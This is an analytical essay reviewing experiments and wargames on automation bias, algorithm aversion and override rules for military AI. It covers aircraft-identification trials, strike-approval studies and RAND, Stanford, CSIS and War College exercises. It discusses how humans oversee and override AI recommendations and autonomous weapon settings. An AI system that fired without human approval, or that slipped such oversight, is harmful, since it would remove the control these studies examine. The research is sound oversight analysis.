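The largest experiment, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), asked 9,000 adults to tell friendly military aircraft from enemy ones. It took place in 2022, with a thousand people each from Britain, France, Sweden, Russia, the United States, China, Japan, South Korea and Australia. The samples were representative of each country's adults, except in China and Russia, where they covered only people in cities.

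Participants learned to classify a plane by the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. They practised on five clear pictures with no time limit, and found out after each one whether they were right. In the first five of the ten test rounds that followed, they had 10 seconds to identify a plane whose features were partly obscured. In the last five, they had 7 seconds and could not see one feature at all.

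After each identification, an adviser usually gave an opinion, and the participant could keep or change the first answer. The researchers varied three things at random: whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still going through it, and whether its advice was right. In about one round in nine, the participant received no advice and the first answer stood.

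Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. Their readiness to switch after advice from an AI depended on their background in AI, which Horowitz and Kahn scored from a short quiz, how much the person had heard about AI, and whether the person had used or programmed it. With other factors held at their averages, someone with the lowest score had a 20 per cent chance of switching after AI advice, compared with 25 per cent for middling scores and 16 per cent for the highest. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their grasp of it.

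The 16 per cent figure is based on only 25 of the roughly 9,000 participants, those who answered both quiz questions correctly. The curve also counts every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so it shows how readily people deferred, not how often deferring hurt them. A separate comparison better indicates whether deferring hurt people. Among those who had done badly during practice, the share of changes that corrected an error instead of introducing one rose from about 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent as background in AI increased.

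Most participants had little to go on apart from the advice. In the practice round, with clear pictures and no time limit, they averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five, compared with the 2.5 expected from guessing. Someone who can't tell the planes apart loses nothing by following advice, and has good reason to follow it if the adviser has passed extensive tests. The advice was about as likely to be wrong as right, but participants couldn't have learned this from the descriptions of the adviser. People who had identified every practice plane correctly changed their answers after AI advice about 18 per cent of the time, compared with more than 25 per cent for people who had identified none. Some of what looks like automation bias in this experiment may therefore be a reasonable response to being bad at the task.

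### Whether a military education helps

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Laura Resnick Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. The cadets were volunteers from a required course in international relations and earned a tiny amount of extra credit. The researchers compared them with the 702 participants in the 2022 survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

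The researchers looked for mistakes in the easier rounds with AI advice, where a careful person could check the advice against the picture. Cadets followed incorrect advice in 3.9 per cent of these rounds and civilians in 9.0 per cent. The shares coded as rejecting correct advice were 44.4 per cent for cadets and 45.1 per cent for civilians, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

All four figures are shares of all rounds, including those in which the mistake was impossible, such as following wrong advice when the advice was right. To better measure what happens when the AI is wrong, the researchers ran a regression on only the rounds with wrong advice, adjusting for age, sex, practice score, attitudes to AI and background in AI. The estimated chance of following the advice was 8.3 per cent for cadets (95 per cent confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1) and 18.2 per cent for civilians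 (15.0 to 21.3).

The figures for rejecting right advice are harder to use. The cadets' percentages are shares of 516 rounds, almost exactly the number of easier rounds in which a cadet had an AI adviser (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 44 per cent = 519). The 516 must therefore include rounds in which the cadet and the AI agreed from the start. If the AI was right in half of the 516 rounds, or 258, the cadets "rejected" right advice in 229 of those, nearly nine times out of ten. Yet these cadets had identified 77 per cent of the practice planes correctly, so in most of the 229 rounds they had probably already given the right answer and kept it.

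This undermines the paper's conclusion that aversion was far more common than automation bias in both groups, so the 44 per cent can't be used as v in the decision model. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem when they call their measure a proxy that cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

Agreement also complicates the results for wrong advice. A cadet who misidentified a plane and then got the same wrong answer from the AI had no reason to switch, so the count of people who followed bad advice excludes that cadet. If cadets did as well in the easier rounds as in practice, they would have started with a wrong answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with wrong advice and switched to one in about another 8 per cent, leaving them right in 69 per cent. Civilians, who got 52 per cent of the practice planes right, would have ended up right in about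 34 per cent. These rough figures are closer to the model's c than the 92 and 82 per cent that the switching rates seem to imply, and they are probably too high, because the practice pictures were clearer.

The cadets did better by both measures, but the reason is uncertain. Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training in military decisions and in working with AI may be responsible, but say they cannot prove it. The groups differed in many other ways. The cadets attended one American academy, while the civilians came from nine countries. Men made up 72 per cent of the cadets and 43 per cent of the civilians. The cadets also answered three years after the civilians, by which time ChatGPT had made AI far more familiar.

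Two results are evidence against a simple explanation based on AI education. After the regression accounted for whether participants were cadets or civilians, their background in AI did not predict who would follow wrong advice, although this linear test could miss a relationship that rises and then falls. The cadets also switched answers only a little over half as often as civilians overall, and at almost the same rate after advice from an AI as after advice from a human analyst. People who are good at a task tend to stick to their answers. A navy that wants the same result might do better by training officers to read a radar picture without the software than by teaching them how the software works.

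The cadets did respond to how thoroughly the adviser had been tested, which made almost no difference to the civilians. They changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when testing had been extensive and in 4.6 per cent when it was still under way. For civilians the figures were 11.7 and 11.4 per cent. Kahn and colleagues regard the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust, and it would be in a force that tests its equipment honestly. But in the experiment the researchers set the accuracy of the advice at random, so the tested adviser was no better than the untested one. A ship's crew would face the same problem if its software had passed every test but was operating in conditions the tests had not covered.

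*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares Airbus and Boeing cockpit designs and concludes that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained pilots.

Neither aircraft experiment could detect omission errors, in which people miss something because the AI did not flag it. Participants made a second decision only after an adviser had given an opinion. The low rate among cadets therefore does not show whether they would notice a missile that the software had failed to mark.

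### Higher stakes and human sources

Ryan Shandler of Georgia Tech and Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky of the University of Haifa studied a decision closer to the use of force than identifying planes in pictures. They asked Israeli military personnel whether to approve strikes, some of which would cause heavy collateral damage. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), which the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* published online in July, reports two experiments with 2,015 participants, who worked with a close replica of an AI decision-support system used in real military targeting. According to the University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, participants assessed intelligence that either an AI or human analysts had provided about a target.

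Participants approved strikes more readily when the intelligence came from people than from an AI, especially when the expected collateral damage was high. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, writes that the team found no evidence of automation bias. Legal scholars have often assumed that officers will rubber-stamp an AI's targets. Shereshevsky argues that they have no evidence for this assumption, but cautions that the experiment is a single study with clear limitations.

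Neither Shereshevsky's summary nor the paper's abstract, reproduced in Schneier (2026), *AI for Military Support*, gives the size of the gap. The finding shows only the gap's direction, so it can't supply a value for the decision model.

The Israeli experiments found that people preferred a human source to a machine, but this does not show that they rejected good advice. They may have trusted both sources too much. Suppose, with invented figures, that officers approve 90 per cent of unsound strikes when a human analyst proposes them and 80 per cent when an AI does. By the study's measure, those officers are averse to the algorithm, yet they approve four out of five of the unsound strikes it proposes. To rule out automation bias in the stricter sense, the experiments would need to include recommendations that the researchers knew to be wrong.

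It also isn't clear that the participants were wrong to hesitate. When more civilians may die, a careful officer should demand better evidence from every source. Demanding more of the machine than of the analyst makes sense only if the officer thinks the machine errs more often, or that its errors are harder to detect or answer for. Participants who had seen only a bare recommendation might reasonably have thought so, which would explain why the gap closed once they were shown more than the recommendation.

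Approval also seems to depend on who is on duty. In a comment on Schneier's post, a reader who went through the paper's tables reported that men, political conservatives and people who felt vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes. If that is right, two officers who see the same information and have the same written threshold may apply different thresholds in practice. Another commenter wondered whether personnel are more careful when researchers are watching, given reports from Gaza of approvals in as little as 20 seconds.

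American officers express similar caution when surveyed. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about AI for strategic decisions. The survey was a conjoint experiment, in which respondents judge invented systems whose features vary at random, so that the researcher can estimate how much each feature matters. Officers trusted AI more if it had a non-lethal purpose, was more precise, left people a degree of control, and came under international oversight. They also weighed the harm to civilians and soldiers against the success of the mission. Lushenko takes these results as evidence against the view that service members defer uncritically to machines.

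The officers surveyed said what they thought of a system but did not have to accept or reject its advice, and what people say can differ from what they do. In the regression on cadets and civilians, a person's attitude to AI did not predict whether that person followed wrong advice. Lushenko's result on human control may even point to a risk. If officers trust a system more because they can override it, adding an override could make them rely on the system more, including when they have no time to override it.

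Caution about individual targets may not mean fewer strikes. Shereshevsky imagines a human process that finds 100 lawful targets a year and an AI that finds 50 a day. Officers could reject nine in ten of the AI's targets and still approve about 1,825 a year, 18 times as many as the human process finds.

### When people can see for themselves

In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, an Australian team including Boshuijzen-van Burken and Baker tested how AI labels affected decisions that participants based on what they saw themselves. In 2024, the team put officer cadets in charge of a simulated remote-controlled gun to protect colleagues at a checkpoint 500 metres away. The cadets watched short films of a stranger approaching or walking past and could shoot by clicking a mouse. Civilians in the area also carried weapons, and the cadets' orders allowed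 them to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent.

In one set of films, the stranger wore civilian or military clothes and held a rifle or a camera. In the other, the stranger was a man or a woman and held a gun or a phone. Some films carried labels like those of a commercial AI system, and the researchers made some labels wrong. Because the rules of engagement implied a correct decision in each film, the team could measure whether the labels led people towards or away from it.

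The labels made no significant difference in either direction, at least in simple scenes where participants trusted their own perception. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues conclude that some of the fears and hopes about such systems may be premature. According to an article from the Australian Army Research Centre, researchers usually assume people will give an AI's output at least some weight, but the findings suggest they may not.

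The experiment had only 54 cadets in its first round and 27 in a second round with altered films, so it could have missed a moderate effect. The result also fits the aircraft task, where skilled participants relied less on advice. A label that identifies a rifle adds little when the rifle is in plain view. The Australian result probably does not apply to the frigate's officer, who cannot see an object 20 kilometres away and has to rely on the software or on other instruments.

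### Whether an explanation improves the decision

The abstract of *Black Box Warfare* reports that "explainable AI" features, which show a user part of the basis for a recommendation, reduced aversion and led to more thoughtful evaluation. Officers who are less averse to an AI may approve more of its recommendations, but this is an improvement only if most of the additional approvals are sound. In the following invented example, an AI proposes 100 strikes, 80 sound and 20 unsound.

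| What officers see | Sound strikes approved | Unsound strikes approved | Total approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 56 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 64 |
| Explanation that helps them judge | 72 of 80 | 3 of 20 | 75 |
| Explanation that only persuades them | 72 of 80 | 17 of 20 | 89 |

Both explanations raise approval and reduce aversion by the same amount, as measured by sound strikes refused. They differ only in the column of unsound strikes, which an experiment can't fill in without known errors.

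Other research suggests that explanations can either reduce misplaced trust or increase it. *What is Human in Judgment?* cites a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the best remedies for automation bias get people to engage critically with the AI's output and verify it independently. Explanations that were too simple, or that demanded too much thought, could increase misplaced trust, especially among people who knew little about AI. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) offers a reason. In experiments where people solved mazes with an AI's help, they weighed the effort of checking the AI against the effort they would save by trusting it. Explanations reduced overreliance when they made checking easier.

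On that account, the information shown to the Israeli participants was promising. According to the same reader's summary of the tables, the second experiment displayed three pieces of source data behind each recommendation. An officer can compare this evidence about the target with other reports, so it could well have improved the decisions. One danger is that the software chooses which evidence to display. Another of Schneier's readers, who described having worked with intelligence analysts, objected that a person looking at the inputs cannot know what the system has left out. Three items that support a strike would tend to raise approval even if the software had omitted a fourth that contradicted them.

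On the frigate, the easiest explanation to check would be a few raw facts about the object, such as its height and speed, which an officer could compare with the label in seconds.

### What the time limits show

Writing an override rule requires knowing how reliance changes as review time shrinks, and these experiments give little help. The closest evidence comes from the harder rounds of the aircraft task, where participants across all nine countries changed their answers 3.4 percentage points more often than in the easier rounds. But the harder rounds had a shorter time limit, hid the plane's tail, which the easier rounds left partly visible, and came last. Any of these differences could explain the increase. Hiding the tail, for example, gives people good reason to rely on advice however much time they have.

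Horowitz and Kahn treated the effect of time as well established by earlier research and did not set out to isolate it. They summarise that research as showing that time constraints make automation bias more likely. This is plausible for an officer at sea, but it doesn't establish how much more likely the bias is with 10 seconds to decide than with 30.

The experiment also limited the time participants had before the advice appeared, whereas an override rule governs the time for review afterwards. Participants had 10 or 7 seconds to identify the plane, which limited how well they could form their own opinion. This may affect reliance as much as a short review does, but it is a separate problem that needs a different remedy. A crew might solve it by showing the officer the raw track sooner.

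A direct test would use the same pictures and advice throughout and vary only the time between the recommendation and the deadline, perhaps 5, 10, 20 or 30 seconds. It would need both correct and incorrect recommendations, because haste could make officers reject good advice as well as accept bad advice. Researchers could then compare the results with the decision model's search curve.

Such a test would also need a rule for what happens when someone fails to answer. In the aircraft task, a participant who ignored the advice could keep their first answer. On a ship whose interceptor launches unless somebody vetoes it, an officer who ignores the machine's answer lets the launch go ahead. The same inattention would look like algorithm aversion in the experiment and automation bias at sea. Results from a task where doing nothing preserves a person's own answer may therefore predict the wrong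 kind of error for a weapon that fires by default.

### Rare errors, repeated use and other people

In the aircraft task a typical participant received AI advice four or five times, and the advice was wrong about half the time. A working system would make hundreds of recommendations and, ideally, get most of them right. *What is Human in Judgment?* cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varies. Officers who have seen the software succeed 200 times may therefore check its next recommendation less carefully than the cadets checked theirs. If so, the cadets' 8.3 per cent is too optimistic an estimate for a mature system.

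Experience can also make people trust AI less. Horowitz and Kahn note that people distrust AI more after they have seen it fail, even if it is normally very reliable. Their participants learned the right answers only during practice, so they never saw the AI make a mistake in the test. A crew that had nearly shot down an airliner on the software's advice would know about it, and might refuse good recommendations for months. To study either effect, researchers would need long or repeated sessions, with rare, deliberately inserted errors and feedback resembling what a crew would get.

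Answering before they heard from the adviser may also have helped participants in both aircraft experiments, because it gave them an opinion to compare with the advice. The frigate's officer sees the software's label first. An override rule could require the officer to classify the object before the label appears, which would provide the independent check recommended in Romeo and Conti's review. This would take several seconds per object, which a ship with 30 seconds could perhaps spare but a ship with 10 could not.

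These experiments measured individual choices, whereas a watch officer works under orders and beside other people. A captain's complaints about hesitation, or a standing order to trust the system, could change an officer's behaviour more than any explanation on the screen. Kahn and colleagues point out that procedures can lead personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, even if no individual operator is biased. They suggest testing this with teams.

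## Wargames that vary how much the machine may do alone

A team can catch a mistake that one officer would miss, but its members can also persuade each other to make one. On the frigate, a radar operator might recognise an airliner and speak up, or might keep quiet because the captain sounds certain. Wargames let researchers listen to these discussions and see what a mistake can lead to. In a laboratory experiment, shooting down an airliner counts as one wrong answer, but in a wargame the country that lost its citizens may enter the war.

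Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, distinguish exploratory games, which examine a new problem, from games that organisers design to run many times and draw inferences from. An exploratory game can turn up a chain of events that nobody had foreseen, but playing it once doesn't show how likely that chain is. Repeated runs can show this, though organisers usually have to script more of the game to keep the runs comparable.

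### Autonomy settings as signals

The best-known exploratory game on this subject comes from RAND, an American research institute. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues, describes a future conflict in East Asia in which China, the United States and America's allies all have many autonomous systems. The players chose how much autonomy to give their systems and used those settings to signal resolve to the other side as well as to fight.

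According to an account that the Sasakawa Peace Foundation in Japan published in December 2020, China began the game by declaring that it would impose its will on the region. The United States replied with a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from Laoshi, the central AI system that supported China's decisions. This did little harm because the carrier was not very modern. Japan and the United States then held a large exercise around the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims. They set the missile defences on their warships to fully autonomous, and China only watched.

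China's AI then sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The American players saw no point in this, and the blockade failed. China turned to unrestricted submarine operations, using AI and ship-launched drones to keep Japanese civilian vessels in port, and an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship was lost. Japan and the United States sent forces to hunt the submarines, and China shot down some of their uncrewed aircraft. Japan and the United States decided that China had gone too far and sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths of the game. China retaliated with a full-scale missile attack on both fleets, which took damage and casualties and withdrew out of range. China declared victory. The American side said that if play had continued, it would have considered attacking China's aircraft carriers.

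Speed doesn't clearly explain the turning points in this sequence, although RAND's summary attributes the game's inadvertent escalation to the speed of autonomous systems. The AI's blockade confused the Americans because they couldn't tell its purpose, and a slower order would have confused them just as much. Sinking the cargo ship and shooting down the aircraft probably seemed low-risk because nobody was on board. The side that had mostly kept humans in charge of its decisions was the first to kill people, after several provocations. Speed may still have mattered within a step, for instance if Chinese systems fired on the aircraft before any officer could object.

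The attacks on empty vessels also expose a weakness in the decision model. A navy might give F, the harm from a wrongful engagement, a low value when the target has no crew, and the model would then seldom require human review. In this game, shooting down empty aircraft led within two moves to a missile attack on two fleets. The harm from a shot includes whatever the opponent does next, which is a good reason to estimate F by playing against a live opponent.

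In RAND's wargame, Japan and the United States mostly had people making decisions and machines in harm's way, while China mostly had machines making decisions and people in harm's way. RAND judged the US and Japanese arrangement less likely to lead to escalation, because people can reconsider an order and governments feel less pressure to avenge a lost drone. It judged China's arrangement the most dangerous. But Japan and the United States, the more cautious side, also lost the initiative, and China largely decided when the conflict would escalate.

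This is a plausible account of one game, but the two sides differed both in whether humans or machines made the decisions and in whether crews were exposed. Either difference could have caused China's escalation, or neither, since the sides also had different players and aims. A fairer comparison would include a side where humans make the decisions and crews are exposed, as in most navies today.

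Governments may also suspend override rules to send a signal. In the game, Japan and the United States set their defences to fully autonomous to impress China. This meant the systems would proceed, rather than hold, if time ran out without a human decision. A navy might establish through careful trials that its officers should approve every shot unless fewer than 10 seconds remain. In a crisis, its government could suspend that rule to look determined, when many airliners and nervous pilots may be in the air.

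Strategists have long seen some sense in this kind of threat. In *How AI could make wars go nuclear* (Vox, June 2026), the journalist Joshua Keating recounts a thought experiment by Michael Horowitz about the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. President Kennedy might have programmed an AI system in advance to fire on any Soviet ship that tried to run the American blockade. If Soviet leaders had believed that the system would fire without an order, they might have been more likely to turn back. Cold War writers compared such commitments to a game of chicken in which one driver throws the steering wheel out of the window. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) also consider how AI could make nuclear threats more effective in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*.

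A threat of this kind works only if the other side believes that nobody will call the weapon off, but NATO's principle of governability requires that somebody be able to. A government could try to meet both conditions by announcing full autonomy while an officer secretly keeps a veto, but a rival can't see a software setting from outside and may suspect that the veto exists. In the Sasakawa account, China's only response to the autonomous warships was to observe them. RAND also concluded that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones, and that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially those meant to calm a crisis.

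An opponent can also attack the link that human control depends on. Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020), in *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, adapted a commercial board game to a battle between American and Russian ground forces of about company size. Participants, including military operators and engineers, played a baseline game and then a version with robotic combat vehicles. Some vehicles needed a remote operator, and others were fully autonomous. The remotely operated vehicles had clear disadvantages that the enemy could easily exploit. Players often used the robots as bait.

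Tarraf and colleagues wrote vulnerability to countermeasures such as jamming into the game's rules, so the result partly reflects their assumptions. The assumptions are reasonable, however, and discussing them changed how the players used the vehicles. A rule that requires a remote operator's approval needs to cover what the vehicle does when it loses the signal. An enemy can use jamming to stop a vehicle that waits for approval, or to remove human control from one that proceeds without it.

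### Advice to the president about a new weapon

In a game from Stanford University and its Hoover Institution, players chose the autonomy setting themselves. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) reports results from 48 teams, made up of 214 people with backgrounds in the military, intelligence, government and academia. The participants had various nationalities, but the sample leaned towards an American perspective.

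Each team acted as senior officials advising the American president during a fictional crisis near Taiwan in 2026. Chinese militia boats were manoeuvring dangerously close to an American carrier group, and one had fired on a helicopter without causing casualties. The crews were overworked, and their defences could not respond fast enough to the growing number of threats. The carrier group's commander wanted permission to switch on a new AI system that would link all the ships' defences, tell friend from foe and choose which targets to engage first. The system had passed its tests but had never operated in a crisis. According to the briefing, letting it fire by itself would make the group 25 to 30 per cent more effective in combat, because it could engage targets faster.

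The president's priorities, in order, were to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation with China. Teams could select several orders at once. Three of them concerned the AI system: the AI could choose targets and fire, the AI could choose targets while a human decided whether to fire, or a human could do both. The others ranged from firing on nearby Chinese vessels to holding fire in all circumstances.

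The researchers randomly varied two facts in the briefing. Some teams read that the system assessed threats correctly 70 to 85 per cent of the time, and others read that it did so 95 to 99 per cent of the time. Some read that only part of the crew had practised on the system, and others read that the crew had trained thoroughly in conditions much like the crisis.

Neither fact had a detectable effect on the teams' recommendations. An earlier version of the study, with 107 players in 21 teams, had found a weak, statistically insignificant tendency towards an effect of accuracy, but Lamparth and colleagues reported no effect with more than twice as many teams.

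This result is surprising because the less accurate system made at least three times as many errors, and anyone using the decision model would want to know the error rate before choosing a setting. One explanation is that both systems were too unreliable for the job. The script later describes hundreds of incidents over three days. In 300 encounters, the better system would misjudge 3 to 15 cases and the worse one 45 to 90. Some of those errors would be missed threats, but a few wrongful shots could start a war with China. If a team sets F at 100 times M, the decision model's threshold for a 20-second review is 0.24 per cent, and both systems would probably exceed it. A team that reasoned this way would want human approval whichever briefing it read.

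The other explanation is that the study was too small to detect an effect. Each team gave a single set of answers, so the sample is 48 teams, or about 24 for each level of accuracy if the researchers split them evenly. Groups of that size give a study about a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference of at least roughly 40 percentage points, such as 30 per cent of teams choosing an order in one group and 70 per cent in the other. Accuracy could have changed the choices of a fifth of the teams without the researchers detecting it.

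In the second move, the president had switched on the system, whatever the team advised. Three days later, an American destroyer opened fire on militia boats and caused many Chinese casualties. The organisers told every team that the system had not performed as intended and asked for a response. In half the versions, China called for calm and withdrew its boats from around the carrier group. In the other half, it claimed the seas around Taiwan as internal waters and moved to control the airspace. This difference did change what teams recommended.

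A team's first choices also predicted its later ones. Teams that took aggressive options in the first move had a 94 per cent chance of taking them in the second (95 per cent interval 86 to 100), compared with 65 per cent (50 to 78) for teams that took de-escalatory options. These figures are less alarming than they seem, because Lamparth and colleagues classified every second-move option except diplomacy and economic incentives as aggressive, including gathering foreign intelligence. They acknowledge that the classification is subjective.

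For the first move, the researchers counted all three settings of the AI system as aggressive, including the one in which a human chose the target and fired. The index therefore doesn't show whether a team trusted the machine completely or insisted on human control. Human teams may have been slightly cautious about the middle setting, in which the AI picked the target and a person fired. They chose it less often than did two of the three language models given the same briefing.

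Keating played a version of this game from the Chinese side in the autumn of 2025, with congressional-style staffers and China specialists from both American parties. His team learned that the AI system had reached 95 per cent accuracy in tests. After a tense discussion, the team chose to use the system but to require a final human order before firing. A few days later in the scenario, the system malfunctioned and fired on an American vessel, killing several people on board. Every group that played that day kept a human in the loop, however dangerous the crisis became.

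In the design that Lamparth and colleagues published, the accident happens whatever the players advise, because the organisers want every team to face the same second move. Keating's team probably could not have prevented it, so the accident does not show that human approval fails to prevent accidents. The script is useful for studying how people react to a misfire, but it cannot show whether a different autonomy setting would have avoided one.

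The players' unanimity is more informative, although choosing human approval carried no penalty in the game. They were told that automatic fire would increase combat effectiveness, but no ship was lost because an officer answered too slowly. Keating describes the game as taking place in a comfortable Washington conference room with coffee and bagels. People who prefer human approval in that setting may still abandon it after losing a destroyer.

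The teams also settled only part of an override rule. "Human decides firing" implies that the weapon does not fire if nobody answers, but it doesn't specify which human decides or how quickly, so two teams could choose the same option with quite different rules in mind.

### What players knew about the other side's AI

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, by Benjamin Jensen, Yasir Atalan and Jose Macias, reports two crisis exercises from early 2023. The 29 players each had at least 10 years of national security experience. They advised Green, a nuclear power whose treaty ally Orange had a maritime dispute with another nuclear power, Purple. The organisers had written Purple's moves in advance so that each round was more violent than the last, and did not tell the players.

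The organisers randomly assigned players to two groups in separate rooms. Both groups received the same briefing on the crisis and the military balance, but different intelligence about Purple's AI. One group knew how capable Purple's AI was compared with Green's, while the other knew that Purple had AI systems but not how far Purple relied on them.

In the first round, each player picked three responses from a menu of 24 that covered diplomacy, information, military action and economic pressure. The two groups did not differ significantly in the kinds of response they chose or in how forceful those responses were on average. CSIS concluded that AI capabilities had no observable effect on strategy.

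The two groups differed in detail. Players who knew about Purple's AI chose 10 of the mildest responses, compared with 4 in the other group. They expected Purple's systems to notice even weak signals. Players who didn't know chose responses in the middle of the scale 60 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent in the first group, partly to find out what Purple could do. Both groups wanted to send more surveillance aircraft and sensors to the region, but worried that an automated warning system might mistake these deployments for preparations for an attack.

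In the second round, Purple struck an airfield and a naval base in Orange, killing about 20 of Orange's personnel and four of Green's advisers. Players had to choose which part of Purple's military network to attack. Again the two groups' choices did not differ significantly, though they discussed the decision differently. Players who knew about Purple's AI talked about disrupting the systems that supported its leaders' decisions, to slow the crisis and give people time to respond. The other group preferred to hit weapons, since it couldn't tell what attacking the decision systems would do. Some players feared that cutting Purple's communications would leave its algorithms working from old information and giving even worse advice.

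The groups diverged after the third round, in which Purple attacked bases, satellites and early-warning radars across the region. Those who knew about Purple's AI recommended limited strikes and tried to leave a way out. Those who did not know chose a harder conventional response, reasoning that a strong blow might end the crisis. This difference was statistically significant, but the groups' estimates of the nuclear risk did not differ significantly in either of the last two rounds.

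CSIS drew stronger conclusions from its null results than 29 players can support. It wrote that AI "does not pose risks on its own" and that its findings contradicted the theory that AI drives rivals into a spiral of mutual fear. Both groups faced a rival with AI, so the experiment had no crisis without AI for comparison. With about 15 people in each group, it would also have missed all but very large differences.

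Even 29 overstates the amount of evidence, because players who discuss a crisis in the same room influence one another. Statisticians allow for this with the formula

effective sample = n ÷ [1 + (m − 1)·ρ]

where n is the number of players, m is the number in each room, and ρ measures how alike the answers within a room are. If there were seven players to a room and ρ was a modest 0.2, the 29 players would carry about as much information as 13 people answering alone.

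The one significant difference also calls for some caution. CSIS describes at least six comparisons between the groups. If AI knowledge affected none of them and the tests were independent, the chance that at least one would look significant would still be about one in four. CSIS acknowledges that the sample was small and that players' age, gender and professional experience could have affected the results.

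Still, if ignorance about a rival's AI makes leaders use more force, governments might benefit from telling each other which systems can fire without approval and what those systems do when no one responds. Navies could test this idea. RAND's players used their settings to threaten, but a government could disclose a setting to reassure. Because an enemy can exploit a known default, a navy might disclose only part of its rule, for instance that its ships hold fire near airliner routes, without revealing how many seconds its officers have to respond.

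### A staff that deferred to its planning tool

In the games described so far, the designers set the machine's authority. Software can also gain authority without anyone granting it, if a staff stops questioning its suggestions. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes two exercises at the US Army War College in July 2025 in which officers worked with Donovan, a generative AI system from Scale AI that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network.

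In the first, staff officers played a game about the Pacific. Because of earlier experience, the organisers discouraged one team from using the AI at the start. As soon as they allowed it, the team asked Donovan for a plan. The plan looked sound, but half an hour into play the team realised that it ignored limits on the available resources. One member still defended it, saying, "The machine said it was okay." According to Wilcox and Metcalf, the episode delayed the necessary changes, and the team nearly lost the game as a result.

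This is a commission error by a group, in which one colleague could use the machine's approval as an argument against the others. Experiments on individuals would miss this. The officers had already found the mistake, so more review time or a better explanation would not have helped much. An override rule for a staff may therefore need to say that once somebody has identified a fault in a plan, the software's endorsement doesn't count as a reason for keeping the plan.

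In the second exercise, students on a course for army strategists had to recommend an American response to a Chinese cyberattack. Their final proposal was far less aggressive than the one the AI, Donovan, first offered. But neither the students nor Donovan considered Taiwan. Wilcox and Metcalf take this as a sign that generative AI can't think of possibilities no one has mentioned, as commanders often must.

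This example is weaker than the first. The lead facilitator remarked that students had been leaving Taiwan out of their proposals since it faded from the news, so the AI failed to correct an existing omission rather than causing it. Nobody had mentioned Taiwan in the briefing or the students' papers, and the researchers don't report asking the system what the group had overlooked. Results from GPT-4o in 2025 are also a poor guide to what the models of late 2026 would suggest.

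Wilcox and Metcalf argue from these cases that heavy reliance on automation narrows the options commanders see and makes them less able to think of new ones. They call their evidence anecdotal. To test the claim, they would need to compare teams with and without the software, because people also cling to the first plan a human colleague offers. A commenter on the War College's podcast *Human Agency in the Age of Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes an academic exercise in which a team of AI agents and a human staff planned in parallel and produced broadly similar results.

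Their practical advice holds up better than the general claim. They want planners to work on a problem before consulting the AI, just as an officer might have to classify an object before the label appears. They also say that users should continue without the AI whenever it begins to erode their understanding of the plan. Unlike most proposed triggers for human review, which depend on the software's confidence or on what is at stake, this one depends on how well people understand the plan. A commander could check this by asking an officer to explain the plan without looking at the screen.

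The article opens with a short story about an officer whose screen gives her 60 seconds to authorise an attack. She can't reach the unit that could confirm the threat, and the system keeps reporting how much harm the delay is doing. The reader never learns what the system will do when the time runs out, which an officer in a real command post would need to find out first.

### Whether human approval slowed escalation

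None of the four games ran the same crisis with and without human approval while keeping everything else equal. In two of them, players either could not choose the setting or their choice could not have affected what happened next.

| Game | Scale | What differed | Could the autonomy setting change later events? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | One game | Each side chose its own settings | Yes, but the sides differed in many other ways |
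| Lamparth and colleagues | 214 players in 48 teams | Accuracy, crew training and China's intentions | No, because the script fixed the misfire |
| CSIS | 29 players in two exercises | Knowledge of the rival's AI | No, because players did not set it |
| Wilcox and Metcalf | Two exercises | No controlled difference | Only through the staff's use of advice |

In RAND's game, the more automated side escalated more, which is the only direct support for the idea that human decisions slow escalation. Another game suggests that human control might do the opposite. In *Artificial Instinct* (2024), George Mason University's National Security Institute ran a Taiwan crisis with a human team playing America's National Security Council, and again with an AI playing it. The human team was more aggressive, especially early on. It decided against using force to defend the islands of Kinmen and Matsu, but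 had warships escort vessels through a Chinese blockade and told China that its attack on an American satellite was an act of war. China backed down in the game with the human team, but invaded Taiwan in the game with the more cautious AI.

That comparison rests on a single pairing, and it gave an AI control of national policy, a much broader power than permission to fire a weapon. Still, the result complicates the question, because the human team's aggression ended the crisis. Escalation in one move may prevent a larger war later, or cause one. Researchers can't tell which happened by counting aggressive choices unless they also follow the crisis to its end.

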